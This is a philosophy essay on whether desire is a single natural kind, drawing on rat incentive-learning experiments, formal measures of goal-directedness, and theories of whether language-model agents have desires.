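Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues from incentive learning that basic drives such as hunger influence action differently from desires. In Balleine's experiment, rats that knew a lever brought food did not press it more as soon as they became hungry, which they should have done if hunger were a desire for food. On Butlin's view, hunger makes food more rewarding, and the rat comes to desire the food more by eating it while hungry.

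The hungry rats readily opened the flap, so the connection between their hunger and the unfamiliar food already existed somewhere in their brains, but it had no effect on their lever pressing. Not knowing that a strange object was filling could explain why a hungry person would not work for it, but similar ignorance does not fully explain the rats' behavior.

Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, holds that hunger is an underived desire to eat, one we do not reason our way to from some other desire. Matthen starts from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps itself in a steady state. Some of this process is automatic, such as sweating when we are too hot, but eating is not. A coral takes in whatever drifts past, whereas an animal that moves has to choose between looking for food, sleeping and hiding from predators. Matthen thinks that such choices require competing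 desires.

Matthen argues that hunger does not correspond to any single fact about the body, so a plain signal of low energy, combined with a general desire to stay healthy, could not replace it. We get hungry when our energy is low, but also at our usual mealtimes, when we smell something delicious, and when we wrongly believe that we had a small lunch. These occasions have nothing in common except that they are good times to eat. Low energy alone would be a poor guide because digestion is slow. An animal that waited until its stores were low, and then ate until they had recovered, would eat for hours and have far too much.

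Human hunger also influences us as reasons do. Someone absorbed in a difficult paper may be hungry without noticing, in which case the hunger has no effect. Someone about to examine a PhD student can notice their hunger and decide to eat later. Matthen contrasts this response to hunger with snacking in front of the television, which needs no awareness of any urge.

This is persuasive about people, but it does not answer the evidence from rats. Matthen says he disagrees with Butlin and Schroeder about what makes a desire derived. That is relevant to Schroeder, who thinks hunger derives from a more general desire to keep the body in balance, but less relevant to Butlin, who denies that hunger is a desire of either sort. Matthen also claims that hunger motivates eating on its own, and that a hungry dog need not know that food will make it less hungry. If so, it is puzzling that Balleine's hungry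 rats needed a further lesson before they would press the lever. Matthen's best reply is probably that hunger did motivate the rats immediately at the flap, where food was close, and that perhaps a desire to eat does not have to motivate every action that could lead to a meal.

### "Wanting" as having a goal

Carruthers often takes a break from writing to play solitaire. After a few games he decides to stop, then finds himself starting another, although he is bored and does not expect to enjoy winning. He thinks an addict can be in the same sort of state, with a much stronger urge. In *Liking versus Wanting*, he argues that this state is a goal, or intention. We usually adopt a goal by imagining the options and seeing which one appeals to us, but here a cue, such as the sight of the cards or a syringe, creates the goal directly.

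He argues that the addict has more than a habit. A habit is tied to particular movements, and we can usually interrupt one without getting upset. But an addict who usually injects a drug will snort it if that is the only way to get it, and will make complicated plans and become distressed if they fail. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* also connects the two ideas by defining a goal as an outcome that an animal represents and pursues because of its incentive salience.

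Carruthers abandoned the draft after a reviewer found significant overlap with "Addiction between compulsion and choice", a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, and the draft now opens with a request to cite that chapter instead. The proposal is still useful here because Carruthers draws a conclusion about natural kinds from it. He says the word "desire" does not pick out a single psychological kind, because in ordinary speech we use it both for feeling attracted to something and for having it as a goal.

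However, the draft treats two processes as one. Carruthers uses incentive learning to explain how a cue can create a goal. The chain reminds the rat of food, and the rat pursues food because its brain has stored the value food had in the past, even if food would now disgust it. But Robinson and Berridge's rats pursued a cue for something that had always been disgusting, which stored value would have led them to avoid. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with experiments in which rats that suddenly needed salt did not work for it until they had tasted it again. So "wanting" in Berridge's sense responds at once to a new bodily need, and the goals in the lever experiments do not.

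Matthen counts hunger as a desire, though Butlin does not. Matthen also reports Holton and Berridge's view that addicts may crave a drug while seeing nothing good in it. On some accounts of reasons, such an addict cannot offer the craving as a reason for taking the drug, and Matthen concludes that these cravings fall short of typical desires. Carruthers, however, counts an addict's craving as a goal like any other.

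### The argument from dissociation

Put together, the experiments suggest this argument:

1. Pursuing something, enjoying it, learning from it and adjusting our actions to its present value are all marks of desire.
2. Experimenters can change or remove one of these marks while another stays the same.
3. They could not do this unless the marks depended at least partly on separate mechanisms.
4. Marks that depend on separate mechanisms belong to separate kinds of state.
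5. So desire is several kinds of state.

The evidence for the second premise is good, at least in rats, and the third is reasonable. The fourth is the weakest, because damage can separate the parts of almost any mechanism. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) gives an example within goal-directed action. Rats with damage to a part of the brain that deals with taste learned to press a lever and pull a chain for food as well as other rats did. But eating their fill of one food affected their behavior less than usual in a test without food. By the fourth premise, goal-directed action would also be several kinds, and it is hard to see where the division would end.

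Boyd would reject the premise too, because he expected the mechanisms behind a natural kind to fail sometimes. A rat with no dopamine looks like such a failure. Healthy animals matter more here, and in them "wanting" and "liking" often go together. Salt shortage increases both. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, reports that people who eat one food until they are full rate its pleasantness at zero and stop trying to get it, though they may still want other foods.

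This reply is only partly successful. Hunger might act on "wanting" and "liking" by separate routes, just as rain both makes people open umbrellas and makes the pavement slippery. A shared cause does not make two effects a single natural kind. To show that desire is unified, we would need to know that "wanting" and "liking" go together for many different reasons, including when no bodily need is involved. Nearly all of this research is about food, drink, salt and drugs, so it is a poor guide to whether people enjoy achieving their ambitions.

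Another reply is that only goal-directed action involves desire proper. Habits would then be irrelevant, and "wanting" and hunger would be influences on desire rather than forms of it. This fits our ordinary idea that people act on a desire because they believe the action will get them what they want. But it makes desire look unified by excluding the cases that don't fit. It would also mean that a starving rat rushing to a dish of unfamiliar food may not want it, and that much dopamine research is not about desire.

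The fourth premise could be replaced with the more modest claim that states belong to separate kinds if what we learn about one does not hold for the other. The most important evidence is then the difference between the salt lever and Balleine's food lever, because the rats in both experiments had intact brains. Someone who had studied only the salt experiment would wrongly predict that a newly hungry rat will immediately work harder for food, so the finding does not carry over from one form of motivation to another.

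But the difference may be due to timing. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* notes that the salt lever stayed out for only eight seconds, and that in training the salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew. A rat that pressed Balleine's lever still had to walk to the food and open the flap. The post suggests that the brain makes two sorts of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, which the brain learns from experience and can extend over many steps. The second is about particular bodily events, such as a salty taste, and fades if the event is more than a few seconds away. Inborn circuits compare these bodily predictions with what the body needs. A rat that is about to taste salt can therefore respond to a new need at once, but a rat at the start of a longer sequence has to rely on what it has learned.

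That would explain Dickinson's walk to the watermelon stall, and why the second action in a sequence changes before the first. There would still be two mechanisms, but they would be parts of one system, and both would contribute to every choice in proportions that depend on how far away the reward is. An experimenter could test this by repeating the salt experiment with a longer gap between the lever and the salt, and something for the rat to do in between. If the salt-starved rats then avoided the lever until they had tasted salt again, it would be harder to argue that cues and actions involve two different kinds of wanting.

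## Whether goal-directedness is one measurable property

Psychologists reserve the term "goal-directed" for actions that pass the outcome devaluation test. Engineers and philosophers use it more widely, for any system whose behaviour is aimed at an outcome, whether or not the system has a brain. If researchers could measure this wider property on one scale, they could compare a rat with a language model without first settling what desire is.

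### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

In the 1940s, heat-seeking missiles and other self-correcting machines led philosophers to ask what such machines have in common with a hunting falcon. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow linked purposeful behaviour to negative feedback, in which the effects of a system's behaviour return as a signal that restrains what it does next. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off when the room gets too warm.

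Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out two conditions that emerged from this tradition. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within a certain range, it makes compensating changes when something disturbs it. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome without those changes. A hunting falcon is both, since it can start from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when its prey moves.

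Neither condition mentions intentions. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer never meant it to.

A homing missile easily meets both conditions, while a thermostat meets them in a limited way. The thermostat can bring a room to 20 degrees from 10 or 15, and make up for an open window if the heater is strong enough, but only by switching the heater on and off.

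A marble in a bowl is harder to classify. It ends up at the bottom wherever we release it, so its behavior is plastic, and if we flick it, it rolls back. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force on the marble is roughly −kx, where x is its distance from the bottom and k depends on the bowl. A thermostat that sets a heater's output in proportion to how far the room is below the target temperature obeys an equation of the same form, so the mathematics is no reason to count the thermostat as goal-directed and exclude the marble.

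Tugby's definition of a disturbance seems to give us a good reason to exclude the marble. When a draught cools the room, the room stays cold unless the heater responds, and we can check this by disconnecting the heater from the sensor. When we flick the marble, gravity acts as before and nothing in the marble has to respond, so the flick is not a disturbance in Tugby's sense. A matchstick glued across the marble's path would be one, but the marble would just stop against it. This argument relies on distinguishing a system that responds from one that merely carries on, which may be hard in more complicated cases.

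### Goals that are never reached

Early versions of this theory ascribed goals to a system based on its past successes. But some systems rarely or never succeed. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching would fit the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse, but also that it is after a bird.

An obvious repair is to say that the cat is after a mouse if it would catch one that came out, but this has difficulties. Tugby points out that philosophers have run into the same ones when defining dispositions such as fragility in this way. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would forget the mouse, although it had been after one until then. Scheffler also noted that the cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not crouching there for cream. Adding "unless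 something gets in the way" doesn't help, because we could never list everything that might get in the way, and the definition is empty if we mean "anything that stops the cat catching the mouse".

Tugby explores the alternative that goal-directedness is itself a disposition, and a real property of the system. On this view, a glass would break if dropped because it is fragile, and the cat would chase a mouse because its behaviour is directed at catching one. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a system can be directed at something it never achieves. Goal-directed systems differ from others in that their dispositions are plastic and persistent. Dispositions come in degrees, so goal-directedness can too. Tugby acknowledges that if the threshold is low, most or even all dispositions might count as goal-directed, in which case the marble would count too.

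This makes sense of failure, but it does not give us a new way to find out what the cat is after. We still have to offer it mice and cream and watch what it does. It also does not follow that goal-directedness is a natural kind. Fragility is a real property of both glass and biscuits, but a materials scientist would not expect to learn much about biscuits by studying glass.

### The intentional stance

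Dennett distinguished three ways an observer can predict what something will do: from the laws of physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance, and held that something has beliefs and desires if this is the best way to predict its behavior.

*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) discusses two objections to Dennett's account of beliefs and desires. The first is that we could correctly predict a lectern's behavior by treating it as an agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that physics predicts the lectern just as well, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing. But this answer raises the second objection. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us either, so whether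 we have any seems to depend on who is making the predictions.

Dennett replied with a story in which Mrs Gardner answers the phone, repeats that her caller is coming home with the boss within the hour, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and would find the human's success miraculous. Dennett concluded that the Martian is missing a pattern that is really there.

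McGregor and Chrisley ask when such a pattern exists. They imagine a scientist with no concept of a goal who studies a small blob. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes, and in over 90 per cent of trials the blob is under the correct chute within five seconds. The ball's release settings determine which chute it will take, but the settings that lead to the left chute show no visible pattern. The scientist therefore does better to assume that the blob will go where the ball will come out. From that end point, she can work backwards to where the blob must be after three seconds. If she secretly diverts the ball with a magnet, the blob goes to the wrong chute, as if it had a false belief.

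If every ball released to the left had come out on the left, she would not have needed to mention where the ball ended up. So how useful a goal is for explaining behaviour depends partly on the system and partly on which descriptions the observer finds simple.

### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the intentional stance to give goal-directedness a numerical score. They imagine a mouse in a corridor with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse's score depends on how much better we can predict its moves by assuming that it is pursuing the cheese, perhaps imperfectly, than by assuming that it is choosing at random.

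The imperfect pursuer chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility is a number for how good the outcome is and β measures how reliably the pursuer chooses well. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. MacDermott and colleagues use this rule because it gives the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single decision, the score is:

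score = average of [ln(probability the pursuer model gives to the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and we choose the β that makes the score highest. For a series of decisions, we add up the scores.

The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, a model with an extremely high β predicts every move with a probability of 1. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln(1/2) is about −0.69, the score is about 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or exactly ln 2.

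If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. This requires e^β to be four times e^−β, so β is ln 2. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot influence. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental, though they note that a minus sign could be added to the scores of avoiders.

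They also describe the score as the amount of evidence for pursuit over random choice, which is a better description than "how goal-directed the mouse is". A mouse that makes ten such choices correctly scores 6.9, but it is not ten times as intent on cheese as a mouse that makes one.

The comparison with random choice also departs from Dennett. He excluded the lectern because physics already predicts it. If we treat the marble's direction at each moment as a decision, "it is heading for the bottom" predicts it far better than random choice does, so the marble would score well. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg stays closer to Dennett here. Xu and Rivera (2024) explain in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that this method compares the hypothesis that something is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a "device", which simply maps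 inputs to outputs. If we start with no preference, and the agent hypotheses make its behaviour four times as probable as the device hypotheses do, the probability that it is an agent is 4/5. In small simulated worlds, the method classed something that ran in circles as a device and something that went straight to a particular place as an agent.

Every measure of this kind faces the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score for doing exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring outcomes in the world rather than the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

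### Ability and effort

A system may also fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its ability a system uses:

score = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model would average 17 cm if it fully used its skill at measuring blocks, but it actually averages 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

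Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, using a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, so a careful model would measure several times. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers the model would build with errors of that size. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted the model with a passage from Wikipedia, so these tasks tested persistence.

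All the models measured less when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and then continued without measuring again. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were nearly perfect at building towers to a given design but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the design. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

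The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, for how many measurements a model took and how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Barrett looked for this kind of agreement between measures of emotion and mostly did not find it. The agreement here is some evidence that these models differ in a single general respect.

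But we do not know what that respect is. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. They mention that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measured each block once could have been strongly directed at finishing quickly. If so, the scores would measure how the models balance two goals, and a model with a low score would not be less goal-directed in general.

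### Signs inside the network

Xu and Rivera start from a definition that, like Dennett's, concerns behaviour. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. They call a policy goal-directed if we are more likely to get it by picking a random goal and finding a good way to pursue it than by picking a policy at random:

score = P(policy, given a random goal) / P(policy, picked at random)

To estimate this ratio, they produce a large set of policies, half by each method, and train a program called a classifier to guess which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a goal, the score is p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.8 gives a score of 4. They also use goals that reward only a few situations, partly because a complicated enough goal could fit almost any policy.

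The test used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. Policies that came from goals were less likely to stay in one state indefinitely and more likely to pass through states with many exits.

Xu and Rivera then trained copies of a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, on school mathematics problems. For some copies they used every piece of each text as a training signal, and for others only one piece chosen at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by the activity inside the network. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies trained on ten random pieces between these two groups.

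So the classifier had detected something general, but this may have been only the way the researchers had trained the copies. All the copies were still learning to predict text, so rewarding a model for one piece of text in each passage is at best loosely analogous to giving it a goal that only a few situations satisfy. Even in the small environments, where Xu and Rivera knew the goals, their classifiers could not adequately distinguish policies for goals that reward few situations from those for goals that reward many. It would be surprising if this distinction were easier to find in a language model.

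### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern goals that an agent's behavior cannot affect. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering about is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other. The same is true if we replace the mouse with a stone, or the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the definition used by MacDermott and colleagues is therefore too permissive, because any agent would count as directed at whatever it cannot influence.

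But the formula gives a score of 0 when there is no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true but harmless, since none of the behaviours provides evidence of a goal. The difficulty is that a mouse searching desperately for cheese that isn't there also scores 0, like Scheffler's cat. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goal-directedness, and we can get more evidence by putting cheese in the maze.

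The measure used by Everitt and colleagues is undefined for the stone. The best a stone can do is no better than random, so the formula divides zero by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard, however, think this measure might work better for the stone because it allows for limited abilities.

Another objection is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just protein, now or later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can test some of these differences, for example by offering the mouse two cheeses, but others will always remain untested.

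A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues strengthens this objection. If the mouse's moves affect whether it eats the cheese only by bringing it next to the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for getting next to the cheese as for eating it. We therefore cannot tell from the scores which is the mouse's end and which is only a means. We would have to change the situation, perhaps by putting the cheese under glass, and see whether the mouse still came.

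Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and if one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use do not allow this kind of circular influence, and methods from game theory that do allow it quickly require too much computation.

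This is a serious practical problem but, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, it does not show that there is nothing to measure. We can also avoid the circle by dividing time into short steps, so that each mouse responds to what the other did a moment earlier. If we then treat one mouse's habits as part of the second mouse's surroundings, we can score the second mouse as before. Its score will describe how it behaves with that rival, and it may behave differently with another.

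Rajcic and Søgaard have separate objections to looking for goals inside a network. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. Some of what determines a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse that is learning to find cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. To test the approach, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers, called weights, which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

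They infer that networks do not directly encode goals. But a network's weights determine everything it does, and anyone could find out which task it had learned by running it on some examples. So the weights contained the information, and the classifiers failed to extract it. The result is a reason for caution about reading raw weights. It has less bearing on Xu and Rivera, who used the activity of running networks that were all copies of one original.

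It remains true that every score depends on someone's choice of what to count as an outcome, but this doesn't make the scores subjective. A passenger walking down a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are objective. Similarly, two researchers who choose the same outcomes and watch the same mouse will calculate the same score. The comparison is imperfect because we can convert one speed into the other if we know the train's speed, but there is no general way to convert a mouse's score for cheese into its score for protein. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a system has no single score for how goal-directed it is, but how strongly its behaviour points to a particular outcome can still be an objective fact.

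They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents, without first specifying any goals. They suggest looking for persistence, among other features. But a system is persistent only with respect to some outcome, so anyone looking for persistence in a simulation has to choose outcomes too.

### When the measures disagree

The measures can disagree even about a mouse. Suppose we give four mice a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, and record only where the cheese was and which way each mouse went:

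| Mouse | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Good sense of smell, always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Good sense of smell, goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Poor sense of smell, does its best and is right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 1 |
| Good sense of smell, always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | −1 |

The last row differs mainly because MacDermott and colleagues chose to leave out the minus sign. The third row shows that a lack of ability can look like a lack of direction on a measure based on behaviour, a problem that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises. But we can remove this disagreement by also recording what the mouse smelled. The mouse always acts on what it smells, so its score on the first measure rises to 0.69.

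Other disagreements would remain no matter how much we recorded. MacDermott and colleagues scored agents that behaved perfectly in a small world with a cliff. The agent with one goal square scored 37.8, while the agent with three scored 16.8, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. Everitt and colleagues would give both agents a score of 1, since neither could have done better.

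These results do not show that goal-directedness is fragmented, because the two scores measure different quantities. One is the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing something, and the other is the share of its ability that it uses. They can rank systems differently, just as a half-full bucket can hold more water than a full cup. Other ways of scoring mistakes also measure different quantities. For example, a mouse that always turns left and a mouse that turns at random score 0 on both measures, but they differ in error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from inconsistency between attempts.

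While a lever still delivers pellets, a rat that presses it out of habit may behave exactly like one that presses it to get pellets, so any score based on that behaviour must be the same for both. The difference appears only after the experimenter makes the pellets disgusting, when the habitual rat keeps pressing and the other stops. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a goal may likewise predict behaviour in familiar conditions and fail to predict it in new ones. They suggest borrowing from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would adapt if the workings of its environment changed. But this definition can classify the same mouse differently depending on which parts of the situation the analyst labels as the environment's workings. Still, the comparison between the rats shows that pursuing an outcome reliably and adjusting when its value changes are separate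 marks of goal-directedness, and that a rat can show one without the other.

To find out whether such marks generally go together, researchers would have to measure them separately. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists intentionality, goal complexity, execution, resilience and adaptation as components of goal-directed behaviour. It also describes a test of goal stability by Chiappetta and Mahari, in which a system scores 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and 2 if it keeps to its goal within a single context. If systems that did well on one component usually did well on the others, that would suggest a common cause. The similar rankings that Everitt and colleagues found are a start, but they come from eight language models built and trained in broadly similar ways. A stronger test would include game-playing programs, missiles and rats, which have much less in common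 apart from pursuing outcomes.

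## Whether language models have desires: what the theories imply and what tests have found

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, to make a program's several failing tests pass. The software around the model lets it read and edit files and run the tests. The model writes a plan, edits a file, finds that one test still fails, and keeps trying other changes until they all pass. Did it want the tests to pass?

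### Action and interpretation

On Stalnaker's version of the action account, the agent seems to have wanted the tests to pass. It was disposed to do whatever its information suggested would make them pass, and when one route failed it took another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, say the same of much simpler agents. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville, where an older OpenAI model controlled each resident using text files of the resident's memories and goals. One resident, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the whole town inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party. Without the goal, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say, little would connect these conversations. They conclude that, on almost every theory they consider, such agents have desires.

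One of those theories is Jerry Fodor's, on which a desire is an inner representation that has the right effects on behaviour. In Smallville the representation is an English sentence in a file. In the programmer's case it would be the request itself, which stays in the text that the model reads at every step. But there is reason to doubt that the text itself is the desire. If the programmer had left the same request in a note on a colleague's desk, the note would have affected what the colleague did, but her desire would have been a state of her, not the note. So we would still want to know what state the request produces in the network.

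Interpretationists such as Dennett ascribe whatever beliefs and desires best explain a system's behaviour, so they do not need to examine its internal workings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that on this view a system can have desires without being conscious or intelligent. To support applying the view to language models, they cite cases in which a model invents a name for something new. A library or a photocopier only passes on meanings that writers have already given to words, but nobody has used the new name before. If the model has intentions, it can give the name a meaning in the way we do.

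Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also applies interpretationism, but he concludes that chatbots have millions of beliefs and just one desire. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac married, and then where a fan of Balzac should go to see the town. He thinks we could have predicted its answers only by ascribing to it the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. For desires, Dennett tells us to ascribe those that a system ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs. Frankish therefore ascribes only the desire to play the "chat game" of giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

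Frankish was writing about chatbots that only talked, and his argument is weaker for agents. He admits that the chat game might also explain everything people say, and that we credit people with more desires because their talk fits with the rest of what they do. Sonnet 4.6 also does more than talk when it edits files and runs programs. A desire to give cooperative replies doesn't explain why it went back to the failing test instead of just reporting the failure. Frankish could extend the game to include doing any task the user sets, but then we would be predicting the agent's behaviour from the task, and might as well say that the agent wants to complete it.

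Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They accept that it is natural to describe coding agents as having beliefs, desires and plans, but they mention several complications. The user supplies the goal, each session starts from scratch, and training seems to leave a model with a patchwork of tendencies that depend heavily on how the prompt is worded.

The first of these seems the least serious, since people often come to want what someone else has asked them to do. It would be different if the agent were a puppet. According to Sorbonne Université's course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude puppets by holding that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain each thing it does. The programmer wanted the tests to pass but did not know which lines the agent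 would change, so the programmer's beliefs and desires do not explain each edit.

Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that models' behaviour depends on wording. If a slight change to a question can make a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that the one playing chess has no interest in poetry. Or the model may have a stable aim behind its varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user.

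### Pleasure, value and attention

If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, whether Sonnet 4.6 has desires depends on whether it can feel anything, which nobody knows. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a system that could not be conscious would have no desires on this account. They also discuss theories that explain pleasure in terms of desire. On one, an experience is pleasant because we want it. On another, which Schroeder holds, pleasure represents a rise in the satisfaction of our desires. An engineer could give an agent something like pleasure in Schroeder's sense by making it estimate, after each action, how far it had advanced its goals. But this can't help the pleasure account of desire, because the explanation would be circular.

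On Gregory's account, the agent wanted to make the tests pass if it believed it had a reason to. It could easily write that people rely on the program, but it is harder to show that it believes this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe detectors trained to identify, from a network's internal activity, which statements it represents as true. The detectors did worse than chance when researchers tested them on negations of the statements they had learned from, so they had probably picked up some superficial feature of true sentences. Oddie's account requires the outcome to appear good to the agent, and whether anything appears any way to a language model may be the same question as whether it is conscious.

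The attention account is easier to satisfy, at least in part. The Smallville residents' software uses their goals to determine whether a new observation deserves attention. Scanlon had more in mind, because he thought a person who desires something keeps noticing what seems to count in its favour.

### Reward without learning

If the reward theory is right, Sonnet 4.6 may have wanted things during training and stopped when training ended, like the juice-finding robot with its learning switched off. Developers use rewards to train a model, but they normally fix its weights before the programmer uses it, so passing the tests doesn't strengthen anything in the network.

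One could object to this conclusion because a model still learns within a session, but it seems to be learning what is true from evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein cite such learning in reply to an argument that models with fixed weights cannot have beliefs. If a prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, a model will often do better when asked for Marie Curie's. One study found that GPT-2, an early model, improved with such examples much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. The coding agent likewise stops trying a repair that has failed. But the reward theory requires the success itself to reinforce whatever led to it, and an agent could learn that a repair works without that happening.

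Schroeder might answer that a standing desire is a connection that can lie idle, like the wiring between a switch and a bulb. That answer works for a sleeping person, whose reward system is still there. But the model's rewards came from people and grading software, which aren't part of what the programmer is running, so the model keeps only the effects of the connection.

Pober's version is more promising because it identifies desire with predicted reward. During training, a network might have learned to predict how well an answer would score, and it might still use that prediction to choose what to do. It would then have something close to a desire in Pober's sense, even if it never learned anything again. To show this, researchers would have to find the prediction inside the network and show that changing it changes what the model does.

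A model with fixed weights is much like Sinhababu's Unconditionable, who act on their aims but cannot learn from reward. It is a less convincing counterexample to Schroeder's theory, though, because the Unconditionable also feel happy or disappointed at the result, and those feelings are much of the reason we think they want things.

### Goals that may fall short of desires

Patrick Butlin, who denied that hunger is a desire, examines the apparent link between being an agent and learning from reward in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024). According to the Sorbonne slides, in a separate 2024 paper on language agents he counts a system as an agent if information about its goals can change it so that it becomes more likely to act in ways that serve them over several steps. By this test, the Smallville residents are agents, and so are chatbots trained on human feedback, with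 some qualifications.

Butlin does not think this is enough for desire, because of Radioman, whose urge to turn on radios has no connection with anything else he cares about. He adds two conditions:

- The agent must use the state in practical reasoning, so that its choices count as mistakes if they don't serve the goal.
- It must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as people do when frustration leads them to give up one of two conflicting aims.

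A language model meets the first condition if training has taught it to work out what serves a goal, but not if it has learned only to imitate people who do. The Smallville residents fail the second condition because their designers wrote their goals, and the residents reflect on their memories but never on those goals.

The programmer's request would fail the second condition because it too arrives ready-made. But Sonnet 4.6 also has tendencies from training, such as helping and avoiding harm, which more plausibly meet the condition because its developers shaped them together. Butlin's view might then imply that the agent wants to help and merely has the goal of making the tests pass.

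To exclude compulsions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action, in Heathwood's sense, if it arrives at the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This rules out drug cravings and mere habits, which bypass such reasoning. But Radioman could also reason about how to reach a radio on a high shelf, so the suggestion helps with the steps an agent takes towards its goals without settling whether the basic goals are desires.

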